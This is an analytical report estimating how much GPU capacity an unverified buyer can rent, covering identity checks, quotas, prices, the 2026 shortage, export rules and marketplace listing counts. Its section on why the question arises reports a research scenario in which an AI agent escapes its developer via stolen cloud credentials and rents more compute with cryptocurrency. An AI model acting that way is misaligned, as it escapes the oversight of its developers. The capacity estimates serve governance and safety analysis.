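# How much GPU capacity an anonymous buyer can rent from cloud and decentralized markets

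## GPU rental and the degrees of customer anonymity

Cloud companies rent out graphics processing units (GPUs), the processors that train and run most AI models, much as they rent out storage or web servers. The customer opens an account, pays by the hour or by contract, and uses the machine over the internet. Before granting access, some sellers require an email address and a prepaid balance, while others require a signed contract and a call with the sales department. The number of GPUs a customer can rent before any seller verifies their identity depends on these requirements, how many GPUs are idle, how many one account may use, and how much money the customer has.

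### What a customer rents

The smallest unit is usually a single card. A data-center card such as Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, while Nvidia's best consumer cards, built for games, have 24 to 32 gigabytes. The next size up is a node, which is one server, usually with eight data-center GPUs and fast links between them. A cluster joins many nodes through a specialized network and can contain tens of thousands of GPUs.

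Memory is the first limit on what a customer can run, because all of a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) normally have to fit in GPU memory while the model runs. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) gives hourly prices for running some open models, which anyone can download. Qwen3.6-27B, with 27 billion parameters, runs on one A100, the H100's predecessor, for $1 to $2 an hour. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, with 122 billion parameters, runs on two H100s for $5 to $8 an hour. At one byte per parameter, it takes up 122 gigabytes, which is too much for one H100 but fits in the 160 gigabytes of two. A model with a trillion parameters would take up 1,000 gigabytes at that size per parameter, and a full H100 node has only 640. Such a model fits in one node if its developers store each parameter in half a byte, which may reduce its quality.

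Once a model is spread over several cards, the links between them matter too. One method splits every layer of the model among the cards, which must then exchange results at every layer for every token (a word or part of a word) the model produces. This is quick within a single machine but would be far too slow over an ordinary internet connection. Another method gives each machine a run of whole layers, so only one small packet of numbers per token passes from machine to machine. This method can work over slower links, though each token takes longer to arrive.

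The largest open models are mostly "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token but need all of them in memory. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, reports in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) that many of these models run best on the newest tightly linked systems, such as Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, which joins 72 GPUs. Eighty H100s in ten neighboring nodes can therefore do things that the same number spread across eighty buildings cannot, so the number of GPUs alone is not enough to measure a buyer's capacity.

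### Sellers, terms and free capacity

Four kinds of seller rent out GPUs. Hyperscalers, the largest general cloud companies (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud), offer them alongside hundreds of other services. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Lambda, mainly rent out GPUs. On a marketplace such as Vast.ai, many independent owners list their machines, and the site finds them customers and handles payment. A decentralized network such as Akash also connects owners with customers, but it runs the matching or the payment on a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many computers. Such networks often reward owners with tokens.

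The boundaries are loose. SemiAnalysis describes hyperscalers that rent a neocloud's cluster and resell the capacity to an AI lab, and renters that divide their clusters and sublet the parts. The company that runs a machine may therefore never deal with its user, and two sellers can count the same GPU in their figures.

Customers rent on three kinds of terms. On-demand rental runs by the hour or minute at a posted price, with no commitment. Spot rental is usually cheaper, but the provider can take the machine back at short notice. Reserved capacity belongs to one customer by contract, typically for months or years. Most of the money is in these contracts. SemiAnalysis found that most large neoclouds want a term of at least a year, and that AI labs sign for four or five years and take whole clusters of at least 50 megawatts, enough for about 24,000 GB300 GPUs. Short-term rental often uses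 capacity left over from these contracts, although many companies, including Runpod and Lambda, run successful short-term rental businesses.

Reservations can also be short. AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work* describes blocks lasting one to 182 days, with a start date up to eight weeks ahead. A block can contain up to 64 instances (rented machines), and a customer can hold up to 256 across several blocks. If each instance is a full eight-GPU node, a single block can contain up to 512 GPUs.

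Providers seldom change their on-demand prices, so when demand rises, the machines run out first and the price jumps later. A posted price is therefore poor evidence that a customer could rent a machine at that price. SemiAnalysis concludes that the share of machines in use is a better guide to on-demand demand than the price is.

Counts of GPUs should also be read with caution, because "capacity" can mean three different numbers. Installed capacity is every GPU in the racks, including those on five-year contracts to other customers. Listed capacity is what sellers advertise or, on a decentralized network, what owners have registered. Some of those GPUs may be busy, offline or listed on two sites at once. Free capacity is what a new customer could rent at a given moment, and it is the smallest of the three and the hardest to observe. It can fall close to zero while the other two grow, as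 it did in early 2026, when SemiAnalysis reported that on-demand rentals were sold out for every type of GPU.

### Who can trace the customer

An anonymous buyer here means a customer whose real identity the provider has not verified, whatever name is on the account. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) reported that US cloud companies had no duty at the time to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI chips. Practice varied by seller and still does, with four rough degrees of anonymity.

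A seller can ask for as little as an email address and advance payment, from a prepaid balance or in cryptocurrency. The provider then knows the customer's email address, IP addresses, payments and usage, but not their name, and possibly no single party knows all of these. The customer could still be traced, because most blockchains keep a permanent public record of every transfer, and an exchange that sold the coins may have identified the buyer. An investigator would have to combine records from several companies, probably in several countries.

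Paying by card makes a customer easier to trace, because the card is tied to a bank. According to Egan and Heim, US law requires financial institutions to run a customer identification program, look harder at riskier customers, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the government. The GPU provider sees only the name and billing address that the customer typed in, and whether the bank approved the charge, so the customer remains anonymous to the provider. The police can identify the cardholder with a legal order to the bank, but the cardholder may not be the person renting the GPUs.

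Some providers check identity documents themselves or pay a contractor to do it. The provider can then identify the customer on its own, check the name against sanctions lists, and recognize a customer who returns under a new account.

Company accounts that go through a sales department leave the fullest record, at least in principle. For a thorough check, Egan and Heim propose that the provider collect proof of incorporation, the registered office, the directors, and the owners' birth dates and home addresses, then verify all of it against government registries and ask what the computing is for. Sales staff mainly want to know whether the customer can pay and how large the contract might become. A legally registered company can also conceal the person who controls it. The US Treasury's financial crime unit has had trouble with such shell companies even in banking, where customer checks have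 been required for decades.

Under the definition above, the email-only customer and the card customer are both anonymous. They differ enough that anyone estimating how much an anonymous buyer can rent should specify which one they mean.

Even without a customer's name, a provider knows how much computing each account uses, because it bills by the chip-hour, and Egan and Heim point out that it can cut off access at any time. But it cannot easily see whether an unnamed customer also rents from its competitors. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to catch this, though they warn that US antitrust law may restrict such sharing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further by proposing that large cloud companies log all use under verified identities, so that regulators could trace computing as well as stop it.

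### Why the question arises

Two debates rest in part on the assumption that anyone with money can rent computing power, or "compute", without vetting. One concerns AI that operates outside human control. In a scenario from *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on how to detect such systems, an AI agent uses compromised cloud credentials to copy itself out of its developer's network. It later pays for more compute with cryptocurrency it earned by reporting software flaws. Only the later step is rental, the subject of this report. Stolen credentials and hacked servers are a separate route to compute, with their own limits.

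*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) states the assumption most strongly, arguing that because cryptocurrency is so easy to exchange for goods and services, acquiring it is "virtually indistinguishable from the ability to acquire resources", including compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) claims only that an AI system with access to cloud infrastructure has opportunities relevant to copying itself. Egan and Heim had already raised the case of an AI that behaves like a computer worm and seeks out more compute, and wanted providers to make sure that whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity.

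How easily money converts into compute depends a good deal on the amount. One A100 can run a 27-billion-parameter model, and even a strict rental market would probably let some anonymous buyers get a single card. An agent that wanted to run thousands of copies of a much larger model would need so many GPUs that scarcity and account limits might stop it, however much cryptocurrency it had.

The other debate is about export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but for years it did not restrict renting them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that cloud computing fell outside its export rules and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Critics called this a loophole. Congressman Josh Gottheimer, who introduced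 a bill on the subject in June 2026, accused adversaries of "simply renting what they can't buy", according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

In November 2026, BIS (2026) issued a rule against using data centers in third countries to get around the chip restrictions. The rule took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires a license for advanced chips when the exporter knows that they will go to a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is about 760 H100s, based on Nvidia's published performance figures. The rule is hard to apply when a data center has never identified a customer, because it depends on where the customer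 has its headquarters.

### Counting obtainable GPUs

The seller's checks, a lack of available machines, the account cap, or the price can each stop a buyer. A single rule combines these four limits.

**Obtainable GPUs = the sum, over the providers whose checks the buyer passes, of the smallest of three numbers: free capacity, account quota, and budget divided by price.**

A quota is a provider's cap on how much one account may run or spend. The rule takes the smallest number because each limit applies regardless of the others. Google Cloud says that a quota is a maximum and does not guarantee that machines are available. AWS warns that a request to reserve on-demand capacity fails if too little is available or if the request exceeds the account's quota. Reserving capacity does not get around the quota, because AWS subtracts the machines an account already runs from the number it may reserve.

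The buyer's budget is an hourly rate they can sustain for the whole rental, and it is split across all the providers they use. The total includes each provider once, with one account, and counts a GPU listed on two sites only once. It applies to a single moment, because machine availability changes and quotas, such as those at Google Cloud, may rise as a customer uses more.

Suppose a buyer has $16,800 to spend over one week, or $100 an hour, and passes the checks of three sellers. The buyer starts with the cheapest seller. All the figures are invented.

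| Seller | Listed | Free | Quota | Price per GPU-hour | GPUs the remaining budget covers | GPUs obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | 90 | 12 | 40 | $2.00 | 50 | 12 |
| Neocloud | 300 | 60 | 8 | $2.50 | 30 | 8 |
| Hyperscaler | 2,000 | 200 | 64 | $4.00 | 14 | 14 |

The buyer rents 34 GPUs, out of 272 free and 2,390 listed. The buyer is limited by free capacity at the marketplace, by the quota at the neocloud, and by budget at the hyperscaler, where only $56 an hour remains.

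If the hyperscaler demands identity documents that the buyer will not show, the total drops to 20 GPUs and the $56 goes unspent. Even ten times the budget would not add any GPUs. If instead another customer takes the marketplace's last 12 machines, the buyer can move that money to the hyperscaler, rent 20 GPUs there, and finish with 28. The loss is smaller because the hyperscaler has spare capacity and still accepts the buyer.

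The total is also 28 if the only change is that the hyperscaler rents only whole eight-GPU nodes, because the budget then covers only one node. Those 28 GPUs are spread across three sellers, with at most eight in any node. If they are all H100s, no node can hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, and the buyer could run it only by splitting it between sellers over the internet.

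## Market surveys: how much capacity is open to short-term buyers

Cloud companies post their prices, but they have little reason to tell the public how many of their GPUs are idle. Researchers therefore survey buyers and sellers about prices, terms and whether machines were available at all. Every month, SemiAnalysis polls more than 100 companies that provide, buy or resell GPU time and publishes the middle half of the prices they report. It checks those prices against transaction records and a few rentals it arranges itself. Its April 2026 report describes how the market is divided and how GPUs became scarce.

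### Contract length and who can compete

SemiAnalysis sorts rentals into three groups by length. The short-term group covers on-demand and spot rentals, plus contracts under three months. Mid-term contracts run from three months to about three years, and many of their customers are AI startups and smaller labs. Long-term contracts run four or five years, and AI labs dominate them. Most of the volume is in contracts of six months or longer.

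An anonymous buyer can probably compete only for machines rented short-term. Buyers and sellers negotiate longer contracts individually, and a seller that expects years of payments will want to know who the buyer is.

Sellers also have reasons to prefer long contracts. A few large deals take less sales work than dozens of small ones. A provider can also borrow against a signed contract and match the loan to its length, which removes most of the risk that rental prices will fall before the debt is repaid. Hourly rentals offer neither advantage, which is why so much on-demand capacity is what providers have not sold on long contracts.

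SemiAnalysis does not say what percentage of rented GPUs are on-demand. If most of the volume is in contracts of six months or longer, all shorter rentals, including on-demand, make up less than half. The on-demand share may be much smaller than that, because four- and five-year deals alone account for a very large part of neocloud rentals.

Even a reliable percentage would not be enough to calculate how many GPUs are free, since that also depends on how many on-demand machines are busy. In a hypothetical pool of 100,000 on-demand GPUs, 5,000 would be free at 95% use but only 1,000 at 99%, so a rise of four percentage points in use would remove four-fifths of the free capacity.

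### From the buyers' market of 2025 to the shortage of 2026

SemiAnalysis also publishes a price history for the H100, which includes its survey results and a composite index. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes the index as a weighted average of prices that the firm collects from hyperscalers, neoclouds, marketplaces and resellers. Hyperscaler prices get the most weight, and for the H100 the firm also blends in its survey data. All prices below are in dollars per GPU-hour.

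| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | – | 2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 4.77 | 3.90 | 2.20–2.50 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 3.60 | 2.70–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 |
| August 2025 | 2.90 | 2.00–3.00 | 1.50–2.00 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
| February 2026 | 2.83 | Sold out | 1.80–2.35 |
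| March 2026 | 2.80 | Sold out | 2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | Sold out | 2.10–2.70 |

H100 rents fell for about two years, with the midpoint for a one-year contract dropping from just under $3.00 in late 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025. Providers had plenty of unsold GPUs and undercut one another to rent them out. Most observers expected rents to keep falling as Nvidia delivered Blackwell, its next generation of chips (including the B200, B300 and GB300), which does the same work at lower cost. During this period, a small buyer was probably limited by budget and account quotas, not by the supply of machines.

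By March 2026 a one-year H100 contract cost $2.35 an hour, 38% more than in October 2025, although prices had been expected to fall. Demand for H100s held up in late 2025 as more companies ran open models. In January memory chips became much more expensive, and server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost. Some operators then delayed or abandoned planned clusters, which kept those GPUs off the rental market. Customers took most of the remaining spare capacity in January and February.

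SemiAnalysis's search for eight nodes of H100s or H200s (64 GPUs) is better evidence of scarcity than the price is. Half the providers the firm asked were completely sold out, and most said they had no GPUs of this generation coming off contract. Across the market, customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. Some of the largest neoclouds had stopped selling single nodes, which shut out small customers even if a node was idle.

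Customers also stopped releasing on-demand machines, even after price increases, presumably because they doubted they could get them back. On-demand capacity normally becomes available again as customers finish their work, so it can run out this way without any new demand. AI labs similarly reduced the capacity available on the contract market when they renewed their existing H100 and H200 clusters.

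Buyers could still rent some machines at high prices. Customers were competing to pay $14 an hour per GPU for B200 spot instances at AWS, or $112 an hour for a machine with eight. That is about six times the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract, though the B200 is a faster chip. A shortage raises spot prices because they move with demand, whereas on-demand machines sell out because their prices are fixed.

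Runpod, a company known for on-demand rental, gave a seller's view that spring in *The GPU supply supercycle is here*. It advised customers who needed high-end GPUs to plan weeks or months ahead instead of hours. It reported that providers were giving short contracts low priority or reserving the right to interrupt them, that payment in advance was becoming standard, and that some capacity was open only to customers who committed to spend a certain amount. The contract prices it cited came from SemiAnalysis. Runpod also sells committed capacity, so it gained from urging customers to commit, but as an on-demand company it had little to gain from admitting that on-demand machines were scarce.

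The same account shows how some buyers could still rent GPUs when they were "sold out." Runpod was adding thousands of GPUs a week, and in the first quarter of 2026 it installed three times as much capacity as its entire fleet had the year before. Some customers must have rented those new machines. A buyer who wanted one GPU and kept checking had a much better chance than a company that needed 64 at once.

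### Why posted prices hid the shortage

The composite index only fell from $2.84 in October 2025 to $2.80 in March 2026, while one-year contract prices rose by 38% and on-demand machines ran out. The on-demand price range stayed at $2.20 to $3.00 from October through January, and after that there was no price to report.

This is because providers seldom change their on-demand prices. They cut a price when too many machines sit idle, and raise it only when all of them are busy and would probably stay busy at the higher price. Posted prices therefore stay flat for long stretches, then change suddenly.

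Surveys can reveal demand that price and utilization (the share of GPUs in use) don't show, because they can include buyers who couldn't rent any. Suppose a provider has 1,000 GPUs at a fixed price of $2.50 an hour. If demand rises from 700 GPUs to 950, only utilization shows the increase, rising from 70% to 95%. If demand reaches 1,300 GPUs, utilization stops at 100%, and neither number shows the unmet demand for 300.

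Posted prices can also differ from what customers pay. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals at neoclouds was $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised on-demand price, from 36 listings by 34 providers, was $3.53, or 29% higher. The two figures cover different periods and different rentals, so the gap does not measure a discount. The transaction index gives more weight to large rentals, which probably get better terms. An anonymous customer who cannot negotiate would probably pay closer to the advertised price, if a machine is available.

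Price levels vary widely between indexes. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives a market rate of $6.53 an hour for the H200 in late November, more than twice the October transaction price of the H100. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, so it is hard to see why it would cost so much more. Price changes within a single index are safer to use than comparisons between two.

### Headroom, prepayment and long terms in autumn 2026

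By September the number of sellers had grown, but the shortage continued. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), SemiAnalysis's rating of GPU clouds, counted 323 providers, up from 209 in the previous edition and 124 in the firm's first survey. SemiAnalysis reviewed 77 of them in detail, interviewed more than 200 users, and wrote that "GPU supply has gone to zero".

Each company sets its own account quotas, so a buyer can raise their total quota by using more sellers, but this doesn't help if all of them are sold out. The "zero" is also a remark in an introduction rather than a measurement, and it describes the market for large customers. ClusterMAX rates managed clusters, and Nanos and colleagues describe their ideal reader as a startup founder with seven to ten figures to spend on computing. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, even $1 million rents about 42 H100s for a year. A provider with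 seven idle eight-GPU nodes in different buildings can't supply 64 connected GPUs, but it can still rent out 56 GPUs individually.

Amazon's statements are more explicit about short-term customers. Chief executive Andy Jassy said in July that the company would not be able to meet all demand in 2026, and probably not in 2027 either (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q2 Earnings*). In October, he said that AWS was sold out for 2026 and largely sold out for 2027, with significant commitments into 2028 (Collins, 2026, *Amazon cloud capacity sold out through 2027, CEO Jassy says*). But he added that AWS always leaves "a certain amount" for on-demand use, and described what had sold out as "all the big chunks" (The Information, *AWS Largely Sold Out Of Capacity Into 2028, Jassy Says*).

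So AWS deliberately sets aside some capacity for on-demand use, rather than offering only leftovers. A company with many thousands of small customers needs such a reserve, or their services would fail whenever they had to add machines. It is unclear how much of the reserve a new customer could use for GPUs. Jassy was speaking about AWS capacity in general, which includes ordinary servers and Amazon's own AI chips, and existing customers draw on the same reserve. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reports that engineers discussing the remarks had trouble getting on-demand capacity even for ordinary AWS machines, and met similar limits at other providers. These reports are anecdotal, but they suggest that the reserve was under strain.

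Customers who turned to contracts faced long terms and advance payment. Aran Khanna, chief executive of Archera, said in December that access to a B300 required a two-year commitment with 25% to 30% paid upfront (Stevens, 2026, *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era*). Archera sells insurance against such commitments, so Khanna had reason to stress how onerous they are. But the upfront share seems realistic, because SemiAnalysis assumes a 25% prepayment on all contracts of three months or more in its price history.

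These terms affect how much money a buyer needs far more than the hourly price does. Renting 64 H100s on demand at $3.00 per GPU-hour costs $192 for the first hour. Renting them for a year at $2.35 costs about $1.3 million, with a quarter of that, about $329,000, due upfront. A two-year contract for one eight-GPU B300 node at $10 per GPU-hour costs about $1.4 million, with $350,000 to $420,000 due upfront.

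A long contract also gives the seller a reason to check who the buyer is, even where no law requires it. The seller depends on the customer to pay the remaining 70% or 75%, so it will want a company that it can assess and, if necessary, sue. A buyer who paid the whole sum in advance would remove that risk, and the seller might then ask fewer questions. But the buyer would then have years of rent tied up with a company that could still close the account.

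### Whether supply eased in November and December

The market loosened in late 2026, at least for customers who sign contracts. Contract prices for B300s and GB300s fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most of those contracts, according to SemiAnalysis data reported by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) in *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). For most of the year, hardly anyone had been able to rent for less than three years because labs and hyperscalers took nearly all new chips on contracts of up to five years. SemiAnalysis attributed the lower prices to new supply and a recovery in trading, and said demand had not weakened.

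The new supply comes from three places. An Nvidia program with several smaller clouds is bringing more than 600 megawatts online, most of it for contracts of one to three years. At SemiAnalysis's ratio of 24,000 GB300s to 50 megawatts, 600 megawatts would power about 288,000 GB300s. SpaceX is building three gigawatts and plans to offer capacity for shorter rentals. The November export rule has made about 300 megawatts that overseas customers had been renting available to new tenants. Buyers could now request as many as 20,000 GB300s in a single order, for delivery from February 2027.

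SpaceX, which rents GPUs to Anthropic and Google, had already cut its prices for small clusters. Parekh reports that the rent for Blackwell chips in these clusters fell from $15 or more an hour to $10–$12, about what the largest customers were paying. Small customers had been paying several dollars an hour more because they had no alternative. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new customers for early 2027 at about $5 an hour.

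The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* also describes a "sudden overhang of supply". In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers say some AI startups are quietly trying to sublet servers they had rented. Brokered capacity may be hard for an anonymous buyer to rent, but it competes with capacity that such a buyer can rent more easily.

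The easing was uneven. In the week to November 28, the B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85 an hour, while the B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52 and the H100 and H200 also rose, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The H100 and H200 are older chips, which a small buyer is most likely to find. At the end of November, Phillips (2026) noted in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that GPU rents had risen over the year while the price of using AI models had fallen.

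Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, responded to the SemiAnalysis figures by saying there were now two markets. Musk said rents for large clusters with fast links were still rising sharply, and prices were falling mainly for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs that did not need such links. SpaceX rents out large clusters, so Musk has an interest in the matter, but the company was also trying to rent GB300s and would accept only machines already running. The investor Gavin Baker agreed that large clusters were scarce. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026), Baker said companies looking for at least 1,024 GPUs could not find enough even when they offered more than November prices. Baker was an early investor in Nvidia, so he also had a stake in strong demand.

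If Musk is right, the market loosened in the part an anonymous buyer would use, since nobody is likely to rent 5,000 connected GPUs without a contract. But all of this evidence concerns prices, contracts and deliveries in 2027, not how many machines a new customer could have rented by the hour in early December. On-demand supply probably improved somewhat, though it is unknown how much, because GPUs without a long-term renter tend to be offered on demand, and because customers have less reason to hold on to idle machines when they expect to find others.

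### What the surveys miss

SemiAnalysis's methods suit the companies that buy its data. It surveys computing providers and established buyers, and it bases its account of the shortage partly on its own attempts to find clusters for AI labs. Someone who wants to rent one GPU for a weekend isn't part of that market. A monthly survey also misses machines that are free for only a few minutes between renters, and these may be most of the supply for a small buyer using an automated search.

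The firm also arranges rentals between labs and neoclouds. This gives it first-hand knowledge of unpublished deals, but as a broker it gains when buyers believe they must act quickly. In April it concluded that prices were more likely to keep rising than to fall. However, it was also among the first to report falling prices in November, which is evidence that it does not always predict scarcity. Its "sold out" entries are harder to check than its prices because it does not publish how many providers it asked or what order size it asked about.

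The surveys leave out some hardware. SemiAnalysis tracks data-center GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, but its price history does not include consumer cards. Consumer cards can still run smaller open models, and their owners may be individuals with a few machines who would never sign a one-year contract with an AI lab. The shortage of early 2026 may have affected these owners much less. Marketplaces list many consumer cards alongside data-center models, and anyone can count the machines directly from the public listings.

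## Listing counts on marketplaces and decentralized networks

Many decentralized networks also publish a running total of the GPUs that owners have connected. These totals can be very large, but they usually include many GPUs that a new customer could not use.

| Stage | A GPU drops out here if |
|---|---|
| Registered | (this is usually the headline count) |
| Verified | it is fake, misdescribed or too unreliable |
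| Ready to deploy | it is offline or faulty, or its owner has withdrawn it |
| Unrented | another customer is using it |
| Suitable for the job | it has too little memory, costs too much, or is available too briefly |

Free capacity is what remains after the fourth stage. The last stage depends on what the customer needs. Almost any idle card can run a small model for an evening, but a customer who needs eight linked H100s may find none among thousands of listings.

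Sites seldom publish a number for every stage, and they use the same words for different stages. "Available" can mean connected or idle. On Vast.ai, "verified" describes the machine, not the customer's identity.

### Fake GPUs on io.net

In the most extreme example of an inflated count, about 1.8 million fake GPUs tried to connect to io.net, a decentralized network, in 2024.

Registering a GPU costs almost nothing. Software on the owner's machine reports its hardware, and the owner can alter that software to report cards that do not exist. Networks often pay token rewards whether or not a customer rents the hardware, which gives people a motive to do this.

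A network can catch many fake GPUs by sending each card a calculation that only a real card of the claimed model could finish in time. Passing the test shows that the card exists, but it may still go offline the next day or have an internet connection too slow for it to work alongside others. In 2024, io.net's counts of registered, verified and cluster-ready GPUs differed widely.

By early 2026, io.net claimed more than 300,000 verified GPUs, but it is unclear how many of these were free to rent. If 1% were idle, online and suitable for a given job, a customer could choose among about 3,000, or about 300 if the share were 0.1%.

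### Offers on Vast.ai

A Vast.ai search comes much closer to showing free capacity. According to the site's documentation page *vastai search offers*, the default search leaves out machines that are unverified or not currently rentable. Customers can also rent unverified machines, so the search misses some capacity. Vast.ai verifies machines automatically, based partly on reliability and performance but also on supply and demand, so the verified count can change even when the hardware stays the same.

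*The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026), a study of a cryptocurrency mined on GPUs, recorded the site's offers on May 31, 2026. It found 10 offers for the H100 SXM, 20 for the A100 SXM, and 64 for each of three consumer cards, the RTX 3090, 4090 and 5090. SXM cards are made for servers with fast links between the GPUs.

The three identical counts of 64 suggest a limit on search results, since a coincidence is unlikely and programmers often choose powers of two as limits. *Vast.ai API* describes a setting for the maximum number of offers a search returns but gives no default value. The sample request in *search offers* asks for 100 offers, so customers can apparently request more than 64, but 64 may be the default. Vast.ai also says that it has more than 10,000 listings and that a search displays only a small subset. The safest reading of the consumer figures is "at least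 64". The H100 and A100 counts are more likely to be complete because they are well below the suspected limit.

An offer can also contain more than one GPU, like the sample offer in the documentation, which has four. Owners can let customers rent part of a machine in groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs, and each possible group can appear as a separate offer. A machine with two idle GPUs can therefore produce three offers, one for each card and one for the pair. Adding up the GPUs in those offers gives four, twice the real number.

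Basu's 10 H100 offers could therefore represent 80 GPUs, if each was a separate eight-GPU node. They could also represent only six GPUs, if they all came from one eight-GPU node with two already rented. Six idle GPUs can form six single-GPU offers, three pairs and one group of four.

A later count comes from overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*, which collects prices from Vast.ai and Runpod once a day. It gives no offer counts for cards available only on Runpod, so the counts probably come from Vast.ai. These are some of the figures for November 14, 2026, with prices in dollars per GPU-hour.

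| GPU | Memory (GB) | Offers | Cheapest | Typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 24 | 30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 | 39 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| A100 PCIe | 40 | 20 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| RTX PRO 6000 (three versions) | 96 | 48 | 0.80 | 1.38–1.66 |
| H100 SXM | 80 | 4 | 2.14 | 2.84 |
| H100 NVL | 94 | 7 | 2.40 | 2.80 |
| H200 | 140 | 13 | 1.98 | 4.61 |
| H200 NVL | 140 | 10 | 3.61 | 4.29 |
| B200 | 179 | 9 | 5.98 | 11.26 |
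| GB200 | 185 | 8 | 8.76 | 9.38 |

The H100 and H200 rows add up to 34 offers. Depending on how the offers overlap, they could represent from about 20 to 272 GPUs. Even the upper figure is about a third of the November export rule's threshold of 760 H100s.

H100 SXM offers fell from 10 in May to four in November, but supply may not have shrunk. overfeed.news does not explain its counting method and may search differently from Basu. Availability on a marketplace can also change within minutes, so two snapshots cannot establish a trend. Both counts suggest that a customer searching the site would have found only a handful of H100 SXM offers.

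A buyer who wants many GPUs soon runs out of the cheapest ones. The cheapest H200 cost $1.98 an hour, but the typical price was $4.61. With $100 an hour, a buyer could rent 50 H200s at the lowest price, if that many were available, but only 21 at the typical price. The earlier formula divides the budget by a single price, so it overestimates how many GPUs a buyer can rent on a marketplace if it uses the lowest listed price.

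The owner also sets an end date for each offer. A customer who rents the machine can normally keep it until then, even if the owner later raises the price for others. A machine whose offer ends in three days is available for a weekend project but unsuitable for a month-long job.

Basu estimates that Vast.ai has about 2,000 budget-tier machines, with cards such as the RTX 3060 Ti and RTX A4000. About 860 of them would have been idle at the 57% utilization Basu reports for the period before a mining boom in spring 2026, and about 120 at the 94% reached during the boom.

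### Akash's count from 2024 to 2026

Akash's headline GPU count is harder to reconcile with its own data. Javed reported "1,000+ GPUs deployed across the network" in *2025 Year in Review*, a post on Akash's blog. Indiebuidl's *Akash Network AKT* (2026) reports that the data behind Akash's console showed 249 GPUs on June 23, 2026, with 119 in use.

The figures for November 2024 come from a counter on the Akash Network website. TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value* reports averages for the first quarter of 2026 from the crypto research firm Messari, and the percentage changes from the previous quarter. The GPU figures for late 2025 below are calculated from those percentages.

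| Period | Total GPUs | In use | Idle | Active providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 645 | 427 | 218 | 73 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025, average | about 786 | about 197 | about 589 | 63 |
| First quarter of 2026, average | 334 | 84 | 250 | 58 |
| June 23, 2026 | 249 | 119 | 130 | 61 |

Most of the difference between "1,000+" and 249 therefore seems to be a real decline. The network lost more than half its GPUs between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and about a quarter of the rest by June. The gap between 786 and 1,000 is harder to explain because Javed gives no date for the larger number. It may be a peak, or it may count every GPU that was on the network at some point in the year.

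The decline came just as on-demand GPUs sold out across the wider market. Some owners may have left because they could earn more elsewhere. But the number of Akash GPUs in use also fell by more than half, and an average of about 250 sat idle while customers at other providers could not find GPUs to rent. Many of the idle GPUs were probably models those customers did not want, or were in machines they did not trust.

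Published utilization rates do not settle this. Javed gives an average of 60% for 2025, while BlockEden.xyz (2026), a blockchain company, reports more than 80% "heading into 2026". TokenPost gives 33.7% for the first quarter of 2026, but 84 busy GPUs out of 334 is only 25%. The 33.7% is probably the ratio of busy to idle GPUs, since 84 divided by 250 is 33.6%. The reported CPU rate fits the same pattern.

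A high utilization rate may also cover only part of the network. indiebuidl cites an Akash governance proposal that projected 80% to 100% utilization for a group of network-funded GPUs, with the A100s fully rented. If that projection was right, few of the 130 idle GPUs in June were A100s.

Revenue provides a rough check on the number of GPUs in use. According to the same proposal, the network took in about $4,950 a day in May 2026. If all that revenue came from 119 GPUs running around the clock, each earned $1.73 an hour, which is plausible for a mix of data-center and consumer cards. In 2025, customers spent $3.15 million, or about $8,600 a day. If 600 GPUs (60% of 1,000) had been in use all year, each would have earned only $0.60 an hour. That is possible if most were consumer cards, but low for data-center GPUs.

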